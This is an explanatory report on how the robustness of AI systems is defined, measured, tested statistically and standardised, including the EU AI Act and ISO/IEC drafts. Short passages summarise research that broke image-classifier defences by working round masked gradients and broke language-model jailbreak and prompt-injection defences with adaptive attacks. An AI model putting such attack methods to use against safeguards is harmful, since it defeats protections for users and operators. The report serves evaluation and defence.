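Researchers give four reasons why robustness has no standard metric. Its meaning depends on the use, people use the word loosely, worst-case scores depend on how hard the tester searches for failures, and exact scores take too much computation for large networks. All four are true, but some explain more than others.

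### Robustness of what, and to what

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. They separate "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that should stay stable, from "robustness to what", the perturbations the system must withstand. They build on Freiesleben and Grote, who treat robustness as a relation between a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. For the road-sign classifier, the target could be the share of signs it reads correctly and the modifier could be fog. The domain would be the range of fog densities and roads considered, and the tolerance would be the largest acceptable drop in that share. The measured drop of 12 points makes the classifier robust if the tolerance is 15 points, but not if it is 10.

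The choice of target matters even when everything else is the same. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a shoplifter detector whose operator may care more about recall (the share of shoplifters it flags) than precision (the share of flagged people who are shoplifters). Suppose 100 shoplifters pass the camera, and in good light the detector flags 100 people, 80 of them correctly. Precision and recall are both 80%. In dim light it flags only 50 people, 45 of them correctly. Precision rises to 90% and recall falls to 45%, so the detector is completely robust to dim light if the target is precision, but very fragile if the target is recall.

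Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of medical image classifiers to show how much the right test can vary. One classifier detects a kidney cancer in microscope images of stained tissue. Its researchers were worried about attackers, so they ran six attack methods at three strengths each on 450 selected image tiles to see how often the attacks caused misclassification. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers wanted to see whether it would still work on a different population, so they trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on further images from that hospital and on a US collection.

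These tests have almost nothing in common, but both studies report the same metric, AUROC, before and after the change. AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The comparison is therefore a better argument against a universal test than against a universal metric. The tests differ partly because the researchers were asking different questions. A hospital could reasonably want both tests for either system, since somebody could tamper with X-ray files too.

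Even the shared metric, AUROC, can miss a problem that matters to a clinic, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose healthy patients score 0.3, patients with tuberculosis score 0.7, and the clinic calls back everyone above 0.5. If a new scanner adds 0.25 to every score, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the clinic now calls back all its healthy patients too. The labels also differ between collections. The US collection records features associated with tuberculosis, whereas the Shenzhen images show confirmed cases. A lower AUROC on one collection could therefore come from the different population or from the different meaning of the label.

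The water-resistance grade for phones shows that a property can have a standard even if it depends on the disturbance. The grade specifies a depth and a duration, so a buyer who wants to dive to ten metres can see that it doesn't cover that. This works because water can get into a phone in only a few ways, and a metre of water is much the same in any tank. Far more things can disturb a road-sign classifier, and their importance varies from place to place. Drenkow and colleagues point out that metrics such as the mean corruption error weight all conditions equally, although real conditions differ widely in frequency and consequences.

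Suppose one classifier gets 90% of signs right in snow and 70% in low sun, while another gets 70% in snow and 90% in low sun. With equal weights, both score 80%. In a country where nine out of ten difficult days are snowy, the first scores 88% and the second 72%. Where nine out of ten have low sun, the scores are reversed. A single standard score would need fixed weights, and no set of weights suits both countries. I think this is the best reason to expect several standards for particular uses instead of one for everything.

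### Loose use of the word

Drenkow and colleagues searched for computer-vision studies published between January 2012 and July 2021 and analysed the 53 that dealt with natural, non-adversarial robustness. They found that formal mathematical definitions were "largely absent". Researchers used "robustness" to mean ordinary accuracy on held-out images, accuracy on altered images, generalization to new domains, or resistance to attack.

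The same review shows more agreement on metrics than this suggests. Of the 53 studies, 38 were about image classification. Twenty-eight studies measured plain accuracy, seven measured the mean corruption error, and two measured the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. The studies differed more in the images they used. Many researchers built their own test sets, and 25 studies looked only at sensor problems such as noise and blur. Eighteen studies also trained the model on corrupted images, and in ten of those the test corruptions appeared to match the training ones. A model trained on one kind of noise may score well on that kind and badly on kinds absent from its training. Two studies that both report 70% accuracy under corruption may therefore have measured quite different things.

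Better definitions would help readers but would not be enough to produce a standard. Research on attacks has long had a precise definition, a distance and a radius, but it fits ordinary accidents poorly. Salt-and-pepper noise, for example, turns scattered pixels fully black or white. A single black pixel that turns white far exceeds an $L_\infty$ limit of 2/255, though a person might not notice it. The review is also dated and doesn't cover language models, although Maloyan made a similar complaint about those in 2026.

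### Scores that fall when attacks improve

Measuring robust accuracy requires a search for the most damaging perturbation, and a poor search can find nothing even when a damaging perturbation exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how badly this can mislead in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were meant to protect image classifiers even from attackers with full access to the model.

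Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Projected gradient descent follows the slope of the loss. If a defence first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. The slope is then zero almost everywhere, so the search has no direction to follow, even though the damaging images still exist. Other defences resize the image at random, so a slope calculated on one run is a poor guide to the next.

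Athalye and colleagues found ways around both. For rounding and similar steps, they ran the real defence to get the model's output but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the slope. For random defences, they averaged the slope over many runs. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits each defence's designers had set. The original scores had been too high because the searches used to produce them were too weak.

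In the same year, Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a score that does not require an attack. Let the margin $g(x)$ be the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. If the margin can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance near the image, then

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{g(x)}{L}\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x+\delta)=f(x).$$

If the margin is 2 and can fall by at most 0.5 per brightness step, no change smaller than four steps can alter the answer. The true value of this maximum rate, $L$, is hard to find, so CLEVER estimates it by sampling many points around the image, measuring the slope at each, and applying extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about maxima, to those slopes.

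Ian Goodfellow, one of the researchers who first described adversarial inputs, objected that CLEVER's estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound. The flat slopes that defeat an attack also distort CLEVER's score. If a network rounds its pixels, nearly all the sampled slopes are zero, so the estimate of $L$ is close to zero and the score is very large, even though pushing a few pixels to the next level might change the answer. Weng and colleagues later extended CLEVER with a smooth approximation like the one Athalye and colleagues had used. This handles known cases, but the tester must first notice that the network's slopes are masked. ISO/IEC advise using such estimates only to compare models, but even that is unsafe if one of the models has masked slopes.

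Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in October 2025, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). Their designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradient search, reinforcement learning, automated rewriting and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. If the shoe shop's supplier claims that only 2% of attacks succeed, the shop needs to know who attacked, by what methods and with how many attempts.

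A standard that prescribed the attack would make scores comparable, but designers could then build defences that stop that attack and little else. This is a serious obstacle to a standard for deliberate attacks. It matters much less for accidental conditions such as fog, because accuracy on a fixed set of foggy photographs doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding inputs that fool the system.

### What a proof would cost

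A mathematical proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the answer would remove the dependence on attacks, but *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed why such proofs are hard to get. The paper covers networks built from ReLU units, a common type that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, so a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ combinations of states. For 300 units, that is up to about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations.

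Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. Their software could skip most of the combinations, and it checked properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, but an image classifier can have millions of units.

Faster methods are less exact. One calculates a range certain to contain each unit's output under every permitted perturbation, then uses those ranges to calculate the ranges in the next layer. If the bottom of the range for the "stop" score is above the top of the range for every other sign's score, the answer is safe. But the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method often fails to prove that a safe image is safe.

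Testers report bounds and estimates because exact robustness is hard to calculate, but that difficulty doesn't explain why they haven't agreed on which to use. Car safety ratings come from a few staged crashes and aren't expected to cover every possible collision. ISO/IEC have also published a standard, 24029-2, on how to select, apply and manage formal methods for neural networks.

### One narrow standard

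Researchers can agree on a score if the question is narrow enough, as they have with the RobustBench leaderboard, which Croce and colleagues launched in 2020. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, and allows attacks to change each colour value by at most 8/255. The leaderboard tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three use the model's gradients, and the fourth uses only its outputs, which helps against models that hide their gradients.

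The organizers also generally exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimization for each prediction. These rules would exclude many of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. If someone finds a stronger attack on an entry, the leaderboard can show the lower accuracy.

RobustBench has therefore settled the target, the modifier and the domain, and it deals with the weakness of attacks by fixing the search and leaving out the models most likely to fool it. It sets no tolerance, because models can be ranked without one. The carmaker could use it to choose a training method that makes classifiers resist small pixel changes, but not to find out whether its own classifier works in fog. Tamponi and colleagues mention a different benchmark, WILDS, for changes in the kind of data a system receives. RobustBench's success is good evidence that separate questions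 can have separate standards.

### Whether ordinary performance is enough

A separate metric would matter less if ordinary performance already predicted robustness. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that it largely does for language models. They tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six sets, which ranged from judging whether a film review is positive to graduate-level science. They ran each question in 24 versions, with changes such as rewording, different worked examples, random added characters and different temperature settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words). A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

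Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness across the combinations of model and question set. On the film reviews, the models got 95% to 97% right and were fully consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. High accuracy alone does not account for this consistency. If a model had an independent 96% chance of answering each version correctly, it would get all 24 right only about 38% of the time. If its errors were instead spread as thinly as possible, 96% of the reviews would each have one wrong answer.

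The finding is useful, but it comes mainly from comparing easy tasks with hard ones, whereas a buyer usually compares several models on one task. Models that perform almost equally well on a task can differ widely in consistency. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two models from the same family, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, differed by one point in performance, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

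Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. That may be reasonable for light rewordings of tasks that models have already mastered. They did not test strong attacks, changes that alter the meaning, tool use or closed commercial models, and they say their conclusions may not extend to these. The defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated are a reason to take that limit seriously. Even at 94% consistency, a shop's AI assistant answering 1,000 different questions would give about 60 answers that depend on the wording or on chance.

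### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use in recruitment, but does not specify how to measure it. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Paragraph 4 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and lists backup systems as one possible way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, including adversarial inputs.

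Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that agreed measurements are missing. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the level of accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but does not require them to declare robustness metrics. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the level of robustness that the provider has tested, but does not specify how to express it. One provider could report a performance drop and another robust accuracy, and a customer would have no way to compare them.

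Providers also have more time than the original law gave them. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. It moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas.

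The missing detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The request covers ten areas, including robustness. The Commission explains that once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the system doesn't meet them. Providers may use other methods, but they don't get this presumption.

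### General rules or rules for each use

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, favours a few general requirements that apply across systems and sectors, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. It also wants them to be clear and prescriptive enough for providers to choose suitable tests. Tamponi and colleagues, who describe the Centre's 2024 report, consider it hardly feasible for robustness requirements to be both this general and this prescriptive. They note that the Commission, in its formal request, allows for rules on particular uses and asks for at least a range of technical options. They propose general standards for principles and terms, more detailed standards for each field, and a regularly updated collection of recommended tests.

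The Centre has a reasonable case. A few general standards are easier to maintain than dozens of special ones, and they can set a strict procedure without fixing the numbers. For example, a standard could require every provider to state and justify the target, the perturbations, the domain and the tolerance before testing, and an inspector could check that the provider had done so. But a provider could follow this procedure and still choose an easy test. To prevent that, somebody has to decide how much fog a road-sign classifier must handle or how large a drop in performance is acceptable in a cancer detector, and those decisions require knowledge of the field.

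### Where the standards stand

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, originally had until 30 April 2025 to deliver. They first planned to cover robustness and accuracy together in Part 2 of a standard called the AI trustworthiness framework, and the record at the Serbian standards institute (ISS), *AI trustworthiness framework*, still has that title. They have since reorganized the work. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry now lists transparency as the subject of Part 2, and the site lists accuracy as Part 4.

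Robustness now has its own project, Part 5. The entry for *AI trustworthiness framework* at DIN, the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's starting date and lists no draft. That date is 15 months after the original deadline and 16 months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply. The work could go faster than usual because CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary measure in October 2025 that skips the final formal vote on an AI standard if the public enquiry on its draft has a positive result. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so a standard produced this way may need correcting soon after publication.

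The international work is further along. Voting on ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, which covers statistical methods, closed on 28 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record, and ISO/IEC still list it as under development. Like the published part on formal methods, it covers how to select, apply and manage methods, and applies only to neural networks. Publication alone would not give providers the legal advantage of a harmonised standard.

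| Document | Subject | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of methods for neural networks | Published March 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for neural networks | Published August 2023 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Statistical methods for neural networks | Voting on the draft closed April 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy of AI systems | Listed as a separate part |
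| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness of AI systems | Project opened August 2026, no draft listed |

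## Specifying what a system must withstand and setting the pass mark

No test can refute the claim that a road-sign classifier is robust to fog, because the supplier can always reply that the tester's fog was too thick. A testable claim has to be more specific, for example that on public roads in daylight, with visibility between 100 and 200 metres, the classifier's accuracy is less than 7 percentage points below its clear-weather level. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, which is still a draft, sets out a procedure for arriving at such claims. It is written for neural networks, but most of the steps would suit other learned systems too.

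### Listing the perturbations

The procedure starts before any network is trained, when the organization describes the domain of use as a set of attributes with limits. For road signs, the attributes might be the country, the light, the distance to the sign and the visibility. ISO/IEC acknowledge that some domains are harder to describe. A shoe shop, for instance, can't describe its customers' questions with a few measurements.

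The organization then lists perturbations in two ways. Working top-down, it divides the domain into parts and asks what could vary in each. The draft's example is a self-driving vehicle, whose surroundings divide into weather, lighting and road conditions. The carmaker could divide weather further into fog, rain and snow. For each perturbation, ISO/IEC recommend recording its type, how much it varies, how intense it gets and a justification. The carmaker might set the limit at 100 metres of visibility because the car hands control to the driver below that.

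The bottom-up method starts from failures that have already happened. If test drivers report that the car misses signs crusted with road salt, the carmaker adds dirt to the list, even though nobody thought of it when dividing up the weather conditions. The draft recommends using the top-down method at the start of a project and adding the bottom-up method during development. The top-down method finds only problems that somebody imagined, while the bottom-up method depends on something having already gone wrong and been noticed.

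Perturbations also occur together, for example when low sun shines through fog. ISO/IEC require testing each perturbation separately where possible, and also testing "meaningful combinations". Ten perturbations make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the organization has to decide which combinations are meaningful.

### Stating the expected behaviour and choosing a measure

The draft describes four kinds of expected behaviour, including stability and sensitivity. Stability means that the output stays the same, so a model should still label a stop sign in fog as "stop". Sensitivity allows the output or the model's confidence to change, but only within a limit. For example, adding a positive phrase to a film review shouldn't lower a classifier's confidence that the review is positive by more than a set amount.

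Relevance concerns which parts of the input influenced the output. A person looks at an explanation of a single decision and judges whether, say, the classifier relied on the sign or on the lamp post beside it. ISO/IEC warn that such judgements are subjective and hard to generalize from one input to the whole domain, which makes relevance a poor basis for a pass mark. Reachability concerns which states an agent can get into. The draft advises statistical testing of an agent's action sequences only if the range of possible outputs is small enough, and the range is probably too large for an assistant that can write any text and issue refunds.

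The next step is to choose a measure. The draft gives a decision rule for some measures but restricts others to comparing models:

| Measure | Use in the draft |
|---|---|
| Performance drop | Pass if the drop is below the threshold |
| Share of test cases that fail under a stated perturbation | Pass if the share is below the threshold |
| Estimated probability of a failure | Pass if the probability is below a critical value |
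| Estimated lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the output | Comparing models only |
| Curvature, or how sharply the surface formed by the network's outputs bends | Comparing models only |

The carmaker could use curvature to choose between two candidate networks, but no curvature value would show that the chosen one is good enough to sell. The draft also mentions entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and suggests that low entropy indicates higher robustness. Low entropy is weak evidence of robustness at best, since a classifier can assign high probability to a wrong answer.

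### Fixing the threshold

ISO/IEC require the organization to set the threshold before the assessment and to justify it from the task, the domain, the particular use and existing knowledge, but they supply no values. This is hard to avoid because uses differ so much, but it means that an organization with an interest in passing sets the threshold, which is the most important number.

If the organization sets no threshold at the start, the draft requires it to set one during development, taking into account a baseline evaluation of the system. This is practical because nobody may know early on what is achievable. But it also makes it easy to choose a threshold that the system already meets. For example, a carmaker could measure a drop of 11 points in its classifier's performance and then set the pass mark at 12.

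It's better to base the threshold on something outside the system under test, such as the harm that errors would cause. Another option is the performance of an existing alternative, such as a human driver or the product that the new system will replace. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends using such baselines to judge whether a score is strong or poor, and adds that they should themselves be statistically sound. Suppose the carmaker's current classifier loses 7 points in the specified fog, and the carmaker requires the new one to lose less. That pass mark is defensible, but it doesn't show that a 7-point loss is safe, and the 7-point figure is itself measured with some error.

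A useless classifier can have no drop in accuracy, so the carmaker also needs a minimum for clear-weather accuracy, say 93%. It may also need separate thresholds for parts of the domain, because an overall drop of 6 points on 1,000 photographs could consist of a 20-point drop on 150 stop signs and a 3.5-point drop on the other 850 signs. ISO/IEC require the tester to evaluate each part against its own threshold.

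Writing down the pass mark where others can see it is the simplest protection against moving it later. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the organization regularly collects fresh data from actual use after release and checks it against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high.

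### Does a 6-point drop meet a 7-point pass mark?

The carmaker tests the new classifier on 1,000 photographs taken at places absent from the training data, and on copies of them with the specified fog added. This fog is thinner than the fog in the earlier 12-point example. The classifier gets 950 of the clear photographs right and 890 of the foggy ones. The fog causes 70 new errors and corrects 10 existing ones, so accuracy drops by 6.0 percentage points.

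The result needs a margin of error even though this classifier always gives the same answer for the same image. A different 1,000 photographs would have contained different signs, some easier and some harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation data noise. He gives the example of two systems that always give the same answer to the same question and get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. The choice of questions could easily produce a gap of two.

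The margin depends on how many answers changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference in score on each question and calculating the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, from those differences. Here each photograph contributes +1 if fog turned a right answer wrong, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. With $b=70$ losses, $c=10$ gains and $n=1000$ photographs,

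$$\text{drop}=\frac{b-c}{n}=0.060,\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}=\sqrt{\frac{0.08-0.0036}{1000}}\approx 0.0087.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 4.3 to 7.7 points. If the carmaker repeated the whole test on many new sets of photographs, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true drop. (The calculation assumes that every foggy sign is still readable.)

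The true drop could therefore be 7.5 points, so the test hasn't shown whether the classifier meets a pass mark of "under 7 points". The draft standard would still pass it, because its rule compares only the measured drop, 6.0 points, with the threshold. That rule is too lenient, because a classifier with a true drop of exactly 7 points would pass about half the time. Requiring the top of the interval to be below 7 reduces that chance to about 2.5%.

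The stricter rule requires more photographs. If the true drop is 6 points and answers keep changing at the same rate, a test with 2,900 photographs has roughly an even chance of putting the whole interval below 7 points. For an 80% chance, the carmaker needs about 6,000. Calculating the sample size before the test is called power analysis, and both Miller and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommend it. With only 1,000 photographs, the measured drop would have to be about 5.3 points or less for the classifier to pass, so a good classifier could easily fail for lack of data.

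Testing the same photographs twice narrows the interval. If the carmaker had used two unrelated sets of 1,000 and got the same totals, the interval would have been 3.6 to 8.4 points. A reader can't calculate the narrower interval from the totals of 950 and 890 alone, so the report should also state the 70 losses and 10 gains. Those counts are also needed if the specification asks for stability instead of a small drop. At least 80 of the 1,000 answers changed, so the figure to compare with the threshold is 8% or more.

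### What zero failures can show

Some specifications are about rare failures. Suppose the carmaker wants the classifier to misread fewer than 0.1% of the large motorway signs that a car passes at close range. At a rate of 0.1%, a car that passes 200 of these signs a day would still misread one about every five days. The tester draws 300 cases at random from this part of the domain and finds no failures.

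If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a classifier passes all 300 tests, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that it misreads less than about 1% of signs, because a classifier with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, or about 4,750 in total if one failure occurs.

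Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples above 30 and warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. It also raises the question of how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. Software testers should ask the same about the test oracle. If the oracle catches only half of all failures, 300 tests with no detected failures put the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 2%, not 1%.

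The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety. If only 100 of 3,000 clean tests were in fog, the limit for fog is 3%. A tester who wants more than 95% confidence can replace the 5% in the formula with a smaller figure, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* suggests for small trials. At 99% confidence, a limit of 0.1% requires about 4,600 clean tests.

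A rule that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would still have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. The carmaker can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows a few failures, as long as it sets the number of allowed failures in advance.

All of this assumes that the test cases are independent. Three hundred video frames of the same sign from one drive are closer to a single test than to 300.

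### Failures found by searching

Neither calculation works for inputs found by searching for failures. Both rely on drawing cases at random from a known population, so that the share of failures in the sample reflects the share in the population. A search such as projected gradient descent picks inputs because they are likely to cause failures. If it produces 30 misread signs in 300 attempts, that doesn't mean the system will misread 10% of signs on the road.

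A search that finds nothing is just as easy to misinterpret. After 300 unsuccessful attempts, the rule of three would put an attacker's chance of success below 1%. But the attempts aren't independent draws, since each usually builds on the last, and the attacker's next attempt may use a different method altogether. (Some methods, such as multi-level splitting, steer towards failures but keep track of the probabilities, so they can still estimate a rate.)

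A tester can estimate how often a particular attack succeeds. If the same attack is run on 1,000 randomly drawn photographs and succeeds on 500, its estimated success rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 53%. The interval accounts for the random choice of photographs but not for the choice of attack, so a pass mark for attacks has to name the method, how much it may change each photograph and how many attempts it gets. ISO/IEC don't prescribe a method, but their suggestions include projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method, which takes only a single step.

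A tester can also turn an ordinary test into a search without meaning to. A tester who tries 50 kinds of fog and reports the one with the largest drop in performance will usually overstate that drop, because the worst of 50 results is partly bad luck. Testing that kind of fog again on new photographs corrects this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises evaluators of language models to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another that they haven't looked at. It calls ignoring this one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

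### Repeated runs and related prompts

Language models add a second source of variation, which Wang calls prediction noise, because their replies to the same question vary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two documents on evaluation in early 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft voluntary practices, AI 800-2, which were open for comment until 31 March. In guidance that builds on this draft, the International Network tells evaluators to run several trials per question and report the uncertainty. NIST's other document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics.

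Suppose the shoe shop writes 50 questions, makes four misspelt versions of each and runs every version five times. That gives 1,000 replies, of which 90% are correct. Treating them as 1,000 independent tests gives a margin of error of ±1.9 points. But if the 20 replies to each question are either all right or all wrong, the shop has only 50 independent results and a margin of ±8.3 points. The right margin is somewhere between the two.

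Miller calls such groups of related questions clusters and reports their effect on real tests. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. On a mathematics test that repeats each problem in many languages, which is closer to the shop's rewordings, it was almost twice the naive one.

The simplest correct method for the shop is to average the replies to each question first. For each question, the tester takes the share of correct replies to the clean wording and subtracts the share of correct replies to the misspelt wordings. The standard error of the average drop is the standard deviation of these 50 differences divided by $\sqrt{50}$. If the average drop is 6 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points. The shop would need far more questions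 to show that the drop is under 7 points.

Running the same questions more times reduces the standard error, but the reduction is limited. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, going from one run to four halves the variance (the square of the standard error). More runs can remove at most two thirds of the original variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. With 200 replies in total, the standard error in this example is 3.5 points for 200 questions asked once and 5 points for 50 questions asked four times.

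Repeated runs are still worthwhile if new questions take a lot of work to write, especially when the tester compares two conditions on the same questions. Wang found that in paired comparisons of language models, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test could detect a difference between two models only if it was at least about 11 points. Pairing alone lowered this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated runs lowered it to between 2 and 4.

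Miller advises against changing the temperature to avoid the variation. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most likely next word, so an assistant that normally answers a question correctly 60% of the time might answer it correctly every time. This would hide the errors that customers would see at the normal setting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also notes that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider processes requests in batches.

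How much uncertainty to report depends on what the shop wants to claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which presents AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed list of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). If the shop cares only about its 50 questions, enough runs will resolve the uncertainty. If those questions represent whatever customers may ask, the interval must also account for the choice of questions, which makes it wider. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed list while the evidence doesn't show a difference on similar questions. A robustness claim is nearly always about generalized accuracy, because the shop can't choose which typing errors its customers make.

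NIST also recommends considering mixed models, which estimate a separate difficulty for each question along with the overall accuracy. In tests with 22 language models, mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. Mixed models also show where the variation comes from. The language models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles. Their results on the word problems varied less when the same question was repeated, but more from one question to the next. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the error more on the logic puzzles.

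Adding perturbations to a specification also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester checks 20 perturbations that have no real effect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64% when the checks are independent. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used a mixed model to handle repeated runs of the same prompts, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its main comparisons. The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among reported effects. The study left its exploratory comparisons uncorrected and labelled them as such. The shop could do the same with any perturbation it thought of only after seeing the replies.

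## Modifying existing inputs

Once a tester knows what a system must withstand, the easiest test inputs to produce are usually altered copies of existing ones. Photographing 1,000 road signs in real fog could take a winter, and somebody would have to label every picture. A program can add fog to 1,000 existing photographs in minutes. The tester may not even need labels for the originals, because knowing how an input changed is often enough to know how the output should change. T. Y. Chen and two colleagues introduced this approach, called metamorphic testing, in a 1998 technical report.

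### A check that doesn't need the answer

Suppose a program calculates sines to 100 significant figures. It returns a value for the sine of 1.234, and the tester has no way to look up the last digits. But for every $x$,

$$\sin(\pi-x)=\sin(x),$$

so the tester can run the program again on $\pi-1.234$ and compare the two results. If they differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, and the tester has found a failure without knowing the correct value. The equation is a metamorphic relation, and the original input, 1.234, is the seed.

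A relation can require one output to be a subset of another, rather than take the form of an equation. If a search for hotels in Sydney returns 1,671 results, it is hard to tell whether the list is complete. But the same search with a price limit should return only hotels from that list, so any new hotel reveals a failure.

Passing this test shows much less than failing it. A program that returned twice the true sine would satisfy the equation for every $x$, and so would one that always returned 0.5. A second relation, $\sin(-x)=-\sin(x)$, would catch the program that returns 0.5 but not the one that doubles the sine. Each relation rules out only some mistakes, so it makes sense to use several.

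### How the output should change

The simplest relation for a learned model is that the output must stay the same, as with the road signs in fog. Other relations specify only the direction in which the output should change. If a tester adds "You are lame" to a customer's complaint, a program that scores sentiment shouldn't rate the message as more positive, though nobody can say exactly how far the score should fall. The most demanding relations specify the exact change. If a customer returns three pairs of £60 shoes instead of two, the refund should rise from £120 to £180.

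The right relation depends on what the system is for. Liao's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, contrasts surveillance systems, which should detect an object whatever its size, with a model that assesses the size of vegetables. Enlarging the vegetable should change the second model's answer. Liao leaves this choice to the developers, since the data doesn't determine it.

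### From seeds to violations

The seeds should come from the domain of use but not from the training data. If a photograph or question was in the training data, the model may have memorized the answer and get the original right but the altered copy wrong. The drop in accuracy then reflects memorization more than the effect of the perturbation. Seeds also limit which failures the test can find. For example, adding fog to 1,000 daytime photographs does not test night driving.

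The tester next chooses how to change the input. Liao asks for changes that the tester can describe explicitly, measure and apply in steps. Rotating a photograph by 3 degrees meets these criteria, but changing its background won't until someone finds a way to measure how different two backgrounds are.

The tester then confirms that the expected relation still holds after the change. A person can check a random sample of the altered inputs, paying extra attention to the strongest changes. This step is easy to skip because the software will produce thousands of altered inputs and compare the outputs even when the comparison makes no sense.

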